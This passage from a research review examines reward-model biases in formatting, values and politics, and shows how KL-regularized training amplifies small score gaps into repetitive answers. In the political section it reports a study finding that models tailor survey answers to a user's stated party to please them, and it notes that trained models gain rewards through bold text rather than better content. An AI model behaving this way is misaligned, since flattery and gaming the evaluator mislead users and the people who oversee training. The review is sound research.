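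| ArmoRM reward model | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% | 28.5% |
| Zephyr (DPO model used as an evaluator) | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 58% | 21% |

Many of these preferences are highly systematic. Choosing the bold version 98% of the time is far from the 50% expected by chance, though win rates measure only how consistent a preference is, not how large the score gap is. The preferences can also persist when a model is retrained to reduce bias. FsfairX preferred lists 68.5% of the time, and OffsetBias, a version of it retrained to correct several other biases, preferred them 84% of the time.

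People show some of the same leanings, but the evidence is weaker. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, 7.6% of the preferred answers and 4.5% of the rejected ones contained bold text. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the preferred answers and 31.7% of the rejected ones. However, better models may use more formatting, in which case users could have chosen those answers for their content.

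Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They started with a public dataset and removed every answer that used the format being tested. A reward model trained on the remaining data chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always beat the same answer without one. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, it chose them 77.5% of the time. For bold text, adding 0.7% biased data raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

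A chance imbalance in ordinary preference data would probably have a weaker effect, because it would not favour the format every time and the answers would also differ in other ways. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model can learn a preference from a tiny part of its training data.

Language models trained with these reward models used more formatting. Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five answers to each of about 59,000 requests, scored them, and ran DPO on the best and worst answer to each request. Bold text and lists became more common with all four reward models, including the one from the filtered data, which had almost no preference for lists when nothing else differed. That reward model may have favoured other qualities that tend to accompany lists.

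The effect was stronger when the reward model kept scoring new answers during training. In a separate experiment, with a starting model that used less formatting, repeated rounds of DPO produced as much formatting after 20,000 pairs as a single round did after 60,000. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also produced more formatting than a single round of DPO. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can add bold text more easily than it can improve an answer's content.

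A preference for one style would matter less if evaluators dropped it when the user wanted another. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested this with 1,097 sets of four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality and similar qualities. For each answer, they had a language model write a request that the answer's style suited best. For instance, the terse, formal answer about armed robbery suited a request for a precise legal definition, and the casual, wordy one suited a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

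A reward model that ranked the four answers the same way regardless of the request would pick the right one 25% of the time. The best of the 24 reward models picked it 49.27% of the time, so it responded to the request but still chose wrongly in about half the cases. A Tülu 3 model trained with DPO got 31%, not far above 25%. Some of the errors may come from misreading the request rather than from favouring a style. Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, although Zhou and Li checked a fifth of the sets by hand.

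### Whether evaluators share their preferences

Convergence between models depends on whether different developers' evaluators prefer the same right answers. The Ties scores do not show this, because they measure how far apart an evaluator's scores for the right answers are, not which answer scores highest. Two reward models could get the same Ties score while one favoured red and the other violet.

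Six of the seven evaluators favoured bold text, and five clearly favoured lists while the other two were neutral. They differed widely on emojis, with Skywork-Critic choosing them 97% of the time and FsfairX 15%. They were also divided on affirmative tone. If these evaluators were typical of the ones developers use, they would push different assistants towards bold text and lists, but not towards the same use of emojis.

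For content, the closest test uses a question with no right answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write, and each vocabulary had about 128,000 to 256,000 of them.

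A small reward model built on Gemma 2 scored "LOVE" at 4.56, "love" at about 4.3 and "wonder" at 4.09. Capitalizing "love" therefore changed the score about as much as replacing it with "wonder". Few people would think "LOVE" a better answer than "love", so this difference may well be a quirk of the model.

The ten reward models ranked the tokens very differently, even when they came from the same developer. Christian and colleagues conclude that developers cannot treat reward models as interchangeable. All ten are built on either Gemma 2 or Llama 3, which should, if anything, have made them more alike. Their differences are evidence against the idea that evaluators share one detailed ranking of acceptable answers.

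The reward models overvalued more frequent tokens, which could push the models trained with them in the same direction. This resembles typicality bias, a preference for text to which a base model assigns higher probability. Two reward models could score most answers differently and still both favor common words.

Evaluators agree more when answers differ in quality. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compares five open reward models with one that scores answers against explicit rubrics, using answers from a test of harmfulness and helpfulness. In the experiments with Gemma and Qwen, the rubric-based model agreed with the others about as closely as they agreed with one another. In those with GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, the rubric-based model's rank correlations with the others were only 0.35 to 0.45. Some of the answers were more harmful or less helpful than others, so much of this agreement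 may reflect real differences in quality. The comparison therefore cannot show how the evaluators would rank equally good answers.

When evaluators share preferences, one likely reason is that they share training data or a base model. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied all learned from the Skywork data, which many other leading open reward models also use. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models with the same base model ranked answers from that model's family higher than the other groups did. This preference was slight but statistically significant, and it persisted among reward models trained on the same data.

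Malik and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning worked much worse when the reward model and the language model started from different post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. This gives developers a reason to build both from the same model. Companies would then tend to reinforce the same habits if they started from the same open model, but different habits if they each used their own base model.

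## Viewpoints: the values reward models favour and the opinions models express

A reward model starts from a language model and keeps some of that model's values after it is trained as an evaluator. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed up the earlier test in which ten reward models scored candidates for "the greatest thing ever". One developer had trained two of the ten on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma 2 scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama 3 scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

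### "Love" and "Freedom"

To see whether this pair was typical, Christian and colleagues used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. The ten reward models, four based on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3, ranked these words as answers to 54 variants of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

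When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the reward models were responding to the question and not simply favouring certain words. The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43.

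On average, reward models in both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based ones averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second word list, covering five moral concerns, gave less clear results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models also ranked the words higher when the question asked for the worst thing, so these three differences may reflect a preference for the words themselves.

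Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the underlying language models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to agency and communion nouns, and found it both in the versions trained as assistants and in the base models. They also compared the assistant versions across all the tokens the two vocabularies share, using the score

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

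where p is a token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The score is positive for tokens that Llama makes more likely and negative for those that Gemma does. The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would use close to zero. "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 assistants, and the gap generally grew with model size.

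### How much preference data removes the difference

Reward models from different developers differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from the two small assistants, with identical data and settings. When they used 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed for about a third of the training, and then levelled off without closing.

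Using a second dataset, the researchers varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data narrowed the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models, and roughly 100,000 comparisons largely closed it. A reward model built on a third base, Qwen 2.5 3B, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based one persisted even with that much data. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed clearly, although their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

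These runs used small models and updated only a limited set of added weights, which may have preserved more of the original preferences than full training would. Christian and colleagues did not train language models with the resulting reward models, so the effect on an assistant's answers is inferred from the scores.

If the inference holds, inherited values should make some models diverge. An evaluator built on Gemma would push an assistant towards love, and one built on Llama would push it towards freedom. If the assistant starts from the same base as its evaluator, the KL penalty will not correct this, because the reference model already has the same leaning. Inherited values should make models converge only if they share a base or an evaluator, or if different bases happen to have the same preference.

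Many open reward models share a base model. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* that about half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models. This is weak evidence about companies that pretrain their own models and keep their reward models private.

### Social and political leanings of reward models

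Audits of social bias also find some preferences that most reward models share and others that vary between models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 evaluators, 16 of them dedicated reward models and the rest mostly language models trained with DPO. One test compared two sentences that differed only in whether they used a male or a female pronoun. In another, the evaluator chose between a continuation of a short text that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. The table shows how many of the dedicated reward models had a statistically clear preference.

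| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotype or its opposite | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Occupational stereotype or its opposite | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Racial stereotype or its opposite | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Male or female pronoun | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The pronoun test gives the clearest evidence of quirks, because only the pronoun changes. It also shows how much reward models can differ. A Skywork reward model chose the female version in about 27% of pairs, and one called Eurus did in about 65%. Even these preferences depend on the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to complete the text, Skywork's figure rose to about 39%.

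The preference for gender and occupational stereotypes is much more widely shared. Typicality bias could explain it if stereotypical sentences are more probable under the base models, but the audit did not test this. For race and religion, an evaluator's base model family was a better predictor of how strongly it avoided stereotypes than its benchmark score was. This fits the finding that values carry over from the base model.

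Political leanings may have a similar origin. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

Fulay and colleagues tested whether the raters' own politics explained the lean by training new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets and three sizes of the Pythia base model, and removed the little political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models still favoured left-leaning statements. Raters' political preferences cannot explain this result, but the experiment does not identify the cause. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have expressed one side's views better.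 The reward models also favoured left-leaning statements on climate and labour unions but right-leaning ones on taxation.

A comparison with opinion polls gives a different answer about whose views reward models favour. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score the possible answers to 493 US survey questions, then turned each model's scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models varied considerably in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched Southerners and people with less formal education best, and people with more extreme political views less well.

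This is evidence of a shared leaning, but three of the seven reward models came from the same project, OpenAssistant. The method of turning scores into percentages also makes small score gaps look like evenly divided opinion, so a reward model with weak preferences may appear to match whichever groups are most divided.

Different kinds of evaluators can also disagree with human labels on the same examples. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied an OpenAssistant reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. After training, it still disagreed with the human label on 26% of pairs. When GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same data, it agreed with people on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after this training, but on only 34% of those it had ranked wrongly both times. Neither evaluator was trained on the other's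 labels, so the overlap could come from a shared idea of what is helpful or harmless, or from mistakes in the human labels that both evaluators avoided.

### How far models' opinions agree

Evaluators' leanings matter for this question only if they appear in what assistants tell people. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models with US opinion polls. According to the summary in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026), leading models matched educated, liberal Americans more closely than they matched the general public.

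Newer models still agree closely on questionnaires. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models from five countries a policy questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates answer before elections. All 66 fell into a narrow centre-left region, and a model's country of origin did not predict its position. The study scored agreement as

100 × (1 − average of (a − b)² / 100²)

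where a and b are two respondents' answers to a question, with "yes" counted as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. Pairs of leading models from 19 families averaged 92.3%, compared with 88.6% for pairs of politicians from the same party. Squaring the differences makes both figures look high. They correspond to typical differences of about 28 and 34 points, where 25 points separate "yes" from "rather yes". Even so, models from competing companies agreed more closely than members of a single party.

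Much of this agreement disappeared when the models voted on real proposals. Barmettler gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. In German, GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision on 97.9% of them and Grok 4.20 on 60.4%, so the two models voted differently on at least 18. GPT-5.4 may have matched so often partly because its training data included the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the proposals. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which parties it sided with in the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

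Other tests find that many models lean left, but not all. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scores models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal) after a role-play of several turns. Seven of the eight models scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, which was not reliably different from zero. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports a left-libertarian tendency in larger assistants but only a weak political signal in small ones.

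*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares the verdicts of five leading models on 100 moral scenarios. Their agreement averaged 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it hardly changed when the models reasoned first. However, agreement differed sharply between easy and hard cases.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other, such as a request for a persuasive paragraph with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini models to favour emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to favour efficiency. Because the researchers designed the requests to force a trade-off, the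 results do not measure how often models differ in ordinary use.

A reply to an everyday request can express values even when the request doesn't ask for an opinion. For example, a person who mentions a loss might prefer a reply that draws on faith or one that is purely secular. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between replies that expressed different values, then had 21 models write their own replies to the same requests. In English, the models almost always favoured secular values over traditional ones, and self-expression over economic and physical security. The models' replies covered the values of only 41% of the people.

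The scores may exaggerate how much people vary, because each person saw only 20 requests while each model's score was an average over the whole set. This difference is less likely to explain the lack of alternatives in the models' replies. In 60% to 80% of cases, four replies from the same model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that put security first. If raters compare only such replies, a reward model can't learn from their choices that some people want the missing alternative.

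### Evidence, policy and quirks

Models may share an opinion because the evidence settles the question, because their developers chose the same policy, or because an unintended quirk biases them in the same direction. A questionnaire that records only the answers doesn't show which reason applies.

Agreement between models also does not show that their answers follow the evidence. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified the reasons for pupils' mistakes in maths tutoring conversations. The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with human experts' agreed labels, and they erred in the same direction. The researchers could see this only because they had an independent set of answers. Political questionnaires have no independent answers to check against, and many of their items mix facts with values. A reward model may favour a left-leaning statement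 about climate because the science supports it, but science alone cannot settle how high taxes should be.

A published policy makes the second explanation easier to check. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues compared five OpenAI models' answers with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. All five complied on 76% of randomly chosen requests, but on only 18% of those where they strongly disagreed. The researchers traced many of these cases to rules that conflicted or were open to interpretation. This method can show which opinions a written policy covers, but it cannot prove that the policy caused them. The three AI judges that checked compliance also agreed only moderately.

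To identify a quirk, researchers need to change something that should not matter. The controlled training runs by Christian and colleagues do this best. Two reward models learned from the same comparisons, so neither the evidence in those comparisons nor the developer's choice of data can explain why one preferred freedom and the other preferred love. The pronoun test works similarly.

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether six models' survey answers changed with the user's stated politics. By default, all six leaned left. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose less, to between 85% and 93%.

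The evidence on gun control does not change with the questioner's party, so it cannot explain the shift. In 75% of cases, the models also identified the Democratic answer as the one the default questioner wanted. They may therefore appear to agree partly because they make the same guess about the user and tailor their answers to please that person. AI judges' preference for sycophantic answers could encourage this, but Törnberg and Schimmel did not test how the behaviour arose.

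The three explanations can also overlap. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left lean follows from the goals developers train for. If so, the lean would result from policy even though no developer chose it.

Models' opinions may come less from evaluators than from example answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning on example answers largely sets a model's stances, and that preference tuning on widely used datasets barely changes them. Preference tuning did change the stances when the researchers widened the difference in values between preferred and rejected answers. Evaluators can therefore shift opinions, but the answers in the usual comparisons may be too similar in values for that to happen.

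### The case for a single cautious default

Developers sometimes want models to behave alike. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) notes that where safety is at stake, developers want a model to behave consistently however a user phrases a request, and treat any departure from safe behaviour as a failure. One could reasonably argue for the same consistency on contested political questions. A model that chose a side at random would give two voters different advice for no reason, and one that adapted to each voter would tell both what they already believed. A balanced summary that takes no side avoids both problems and is easier for outsiders to check.

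The survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues offers some support for this view. In all five countries, people's preferences centred on the balanced replies, though many individuals clearly leaned one way. The models' replies were not balanced in this sense. A deliberately balanced default might therefore suit more people than the values models express now.

However, caution can favour the status quo when a model must vote yes or no. In Barmettler's referendums, Grok voted yes on only 3 of 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which suggests an aversion to change. The models could not give a balanced answer, so these results do not show how they would explain the same proposals to a voter who asked for help.

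An alternative is to train a model to reproduce the spread of public opinion, as Jo (2026) did in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*. Such a model is useful for simulating a survey, but a voter who asked it a question once would get a single opinion drawn at random.

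## How training turns a small score gap into a dominant answer

Many of the preferences that audits find in evaluators are slight. If a reward model scores "a river" 0.2 points above three other good metaphors for time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the river only a 55% chance of being preferred to any one of them. Training on those scores can still produce a model that answers "a river" almost every time. How much training amplifies the lead depends largely on β, the strength of the KL penalty.

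### The best probabilities under a KL penalty

For each request, reinforcement learning against a reward model maximises the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). If a model could adopt any probabilities at all, the best ones would be

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the score gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) turns the quantity to maximise into

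β log Z − β · average of log(π(y)/π*(y))

The first term does not depend on π. The average in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The model therefore does best when π equals π*.

Z cancels out when one compares two answers, A and B:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that the evaluator prefers A to B are exp(r(A) − r(B)). The best model's odds of giving A rather than B are therefore the evaluator's odds, raised to the power 1/β, times the reference model's odds. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 10.

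Suppose the reference model gives the river, the pickpocket, the weaver and the candle 25% each, and the reward model scores the river 0.2 above the other three.

| β | River | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 2% |

The preference hardly shows at β = 1, but at β = 0.05, someone who asked fifty times would get the river about 47 times. Only the ratio of the gap to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

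The formula also applies to DPO, which aims at the same tilted probabilities. As Liu and colleagues explain, DPO rearranges the same optimum so that the language model's own probabilities stand in for the reward. In either method, consistent labels can make the gap large even when the difference between two answers is trivial. If an AI judge prefers one of them every time, widening the gap always improves the fit to the labels.

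If two models each use the four metaphors equally often before training, they choose the same one 25% of the time. If both evaluators score the river 0.2 higher than the other metaphors, training at β = 0.1 raises that to 53%. If one evaluator gives the 0.2 advantage to the river and the other gives it to the pickpocket, the models match only 16% of the time after training.

### What happens when scores are exactly equal

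If two answers have the same score, the exponential term equals 1 and their odds relative to each other stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model gives the four metaphors 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%, training with an evaluator that scores them equally leaves those percentages unchanged. Any worse answers become less likely, and the four good ones gain probability in proportion. Removing an evaluator's quirk therefore cannot create variety that the reference model lacked.

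GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use these results in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to examine whether the optimum gives every high-scoring answer a high probability. They find that under common settings the optimum often has a single peak, so even perfect training would produce a repetitive model.

A weak penalty can produce a single peak. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a score gap of 0.1 between two otherwise equally likely answers makes the higher-scoring one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. A single peak can also occur when scores are equal, if the reference model already strongly favours one answer. Equal scores are typical of RLVR, where every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1.

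When the answer that the reference model favours has the lower score, the two effects pull in opposite directions. They balance at only one value of β:

β = (r(B) − r(A)) / (log π_ref(A) − log π_ref(B))

In one of the paper's examples, answer A scores 0.75 and answer B scores 1.0, but A is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model. The two become equally likely when the penalty strength, β, is 0.132. A is more likely above that value and B below it. At β = 0.01, B would be about ten billion times as likely as A. A developer would need luck to find a value that kept both answers common, and more luck to balance several answers on every request.

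Some developers use a different penalty, the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this penalty leads to a different optimum, which can also have a single peak. Many researchers had expected forward KL to preserve more variety.

Researchers tested the case of equal rewards by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to choose 1 or 2 at random. It earned a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They tried several values of β and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

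The formula explains why 1 had an advantage, but not why any run settled on 2. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting model's odds, so the training process itself must have affected the outcome. The experiment had no learned evaluator, so a model can become repetitive without any evaluator quirk.

Training on ordinary requests reduced variety much less. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests from WildChat, using a Skywork reward model and GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They collected ten answers to each test prompt before and after training. The average number of distinct answers per prompt went from 4.01 to 3.96, a difference well within the margin of error. The average distance between the answers' embeddings fell from 0.220 to 0.193. Either the score gaps between acceptable answers were small relative to β, or training stopped long before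 it reached the optimum.

### Typicality bias

One preference that most evaluators might share is typicality bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that, at equal quality, people prefer text that is more familiar and predictable. They cite psychological findings that people like things more after repeated exposure, and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They write the reward as

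r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

plus a noise term. Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and the probability under a base model stands in for how typical the text is. If α is above zero, the more probable of two equally good answers gets the higher score.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. They calculated each answer's average log probability per token under two large base models, and tested whether the difference between the two answers predicted which one people rated more helpful.

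More typical answers did win more often. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was unusually typical compared with its rival (one standard deviation above the average difference) was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than one that was unusually untypical. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness lowered the estimates to between 0.46 and 0.49.

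Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and calculated each answer's probability under five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. GPT-4 labeled one of these datasets, so the pattern is not limited to human raters. However, this second test did not adjust for quality, and good answers may be more probable than bad ones.

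The first test has a milder version of the same problem. Two answers with equal correctness ratings can still differ in clarity or completeness. If clear writing is more probable under a base model, part of α reflects a real difference in quality.

Adding this bias to the tilting formula gives a simple result for answers of equal quality:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

Training raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than 1 and then rescales them to add up to 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. For example, if the reference model gives four equally good metaphors probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the first becomes more likely and the last becomes less likely.

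| Exponent | River | Pickpocket | Weaver | Candle | Chance that two such models match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 (α = β) | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 39% |
| 5 (α = 4β) | 79% | 19% | 2% | 0% | 66% |

A weak bias is enough. With α and β both at 0.1, the river leads the candle by 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14 points. An evaluator with that gap would choose the river over the candle only 53% of the time.

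The last column shows why typicality bias might make models converge. Different companies' base models learn from overlapping text, so the same answers may be likely under each of them. Evaluators that disagreed about most details could then still rate the same answer highest, and training would push every model towards it. The similar estimates from Llama and GLM are consistent with this explanation. But typicality bias makes a base model's most likely answers even more likely, so it would make models differ more on questions where those answers already differ, as Gemma's and Llama's do with "Love" and "Freedom".

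The estimates do not show how strong the effect is in practice, because the formula and the measurement use different scales. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the first scale is only 0.0057 on the second. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% barely change. At β = 0.001, however, the exponent is 6.7 again. The two scales match for one-token answers, but most of HelpSteer's answers are much longer, so the estimate may not apply to answers that short.

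Better reward models would not remove typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model which learns people's preferences perfectly also learns their preference for conventional answers, and that collecting more comparisons does not help. However, models do not always lose variety. In the paper's experiments with supervised fine-tuning, some models were more varied than the data they were meant to match, depending on the model and dataset.

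### Preference collapse

A model can also become repetitive when the evaluator is unbiased but people disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a request where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A perfect reward model scores the first answer only about 0.04 points higher. Without a KL penalty, the highest-scoring policy is to give that answer every time.

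A penalty softens the effect. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the majority's choice makes up 60% of the output at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. But the penalty also brings in the reference model's biases. Suppose 60% of people prefer the pickpocket to the river, while the reference model chooses the river nine times out of ten. At β = 1, the trained model chooses the pickpocket only 14% of the time. Its choices match people's preferences at β = 1 only if the reference model was evenly split. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family doesn't remove this distortion. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference model gives one answer almost no probability, and the trained model then hardly ever gives that answer, even if many people prefer it.

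They also compared reference and reward models on pairs of replies sampled from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model often gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. Length is one likely reason, because every extra token multiplies a reply's probability by a number below 1, so a long reply is usually far less probable than a short one.

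This comparison overstates how much training narrows the range of ideas. The river can appear in thousands of differently worded answers, each with a tiny probability, so one wording can be far more probable than another even if the ideas they express are equally common.

It is also debatable whether a model's answers should match the proportions of people's preferences. If 51% of people prefer the river, an even mix of answers would serve people about as well as mentioning the river 51% of the time. But a model that always gives the river never gives the other 49% what they prefer. If narrow majorities of raters at several companies preferred the river, each company's model would drop the same minority choice, and the models would converge.

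### Forced choices between equal answers

When raters break ties at random, the forced choice weakens real differences in quality. Liu and colleagues calculate by how much, using a parameter θ that controls how often raters see a tie. If the true gap between two answers is Δ, an ordinary reward model learns

Δ + log( (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ)) )

At θ = 3, raters call two equal answers a tie half the time, and the reward model learns a true gap of 1 as 0.77. When Δ is zero, the added term is also zero, so equal answers still get equal scores. But a developer who lowered β to compensate for the weakened quality differences would also magnify any quirks the evaluator had.

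The formula assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out chance imbalances. Liu and colleagues reprint examples from a public Anthropic dataset on which other researchers had trained ten reward models. In three of these examples, including the request for help with a running routine, the ten models' average score gap between the two replies was almost zero. But the gaps had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.36, so an individual reward model could favour either reply.

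Training would magnify these accidental preferences as readily as real ones. At β = 0.1, a score gap of 0.22 makes one answer 9 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 0.36 makes it 37 times as likely. Since the direction of these preferences varies from one reward model to the next, magnifying them would not make different models alike.

If raters instead break ties by familiarity, and 60% of them choose the river over an equally good rival, the reward model learns a score gap of 0.41. Training at β = 0.1 then multiplies the river's odds against that rival by 58. Raters at other companies would probably find the river familiar too, so their models would also shift toward it.

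### Whether the KL penalty prevents collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum under a KL penalty does too. This seems to rule out collapse onto one answer or a few, and the paper concludes that it does.

Under the tilting formula, any answer that was possible before training remains possible, because multiplying a positive number by an exponential never gives zero. But it can become very rare. In the example with β = 0.05, the pickpocket answer has a probability of 1.7%, so a user would see it about once in 58 answers on average. At β = 0.001 with a gap of 0.1, no user would ever see the lower-scoring answer.

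The guarantee also describes the optimum, which actual training may not reach. Several papers from 2026 explain why.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path that training takes. A model learns from answers that it writes itself, so it gets more practice with its common answers than with its rare ones. In their simplified setting, the odds between answers i and j change at the rate

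d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's current average. Suppose the model gives the river 30% of the time, the pickpocket 20% and bad answers 50%. Good answers earn 1 and bad ones 0, so the average is 0.5 and both metaphors have an advantage of 0.5. The river's side of the equation is 0.15 and the pickpocket's is 0.10. The river pulls ahead although the two have equal rewards.

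Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, which is too strong for a model trained with a KL penalty. The equation leaves out this penalty, which pulls the model back towards the reference odds. They say the penalty "merely opposes this pressure" towards collapse and needs careful tuning. If the penalty weight β is small, the pull is weak, and training may end before it has restored the balance. The drift also slows as bad answers become rare, because the advantage of the good ones shrinks towards zero. If every answer had the same reward, there would be no drift.

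This mechanism fits the experiment with 1 and 2, where runs settled on one number despite equal rewards. Sinha and colleagues found something similar in a game on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. A model trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, even with a bonus for randomness. But the grid is far simpler than language, and the experiment shows only that the problem can arise.

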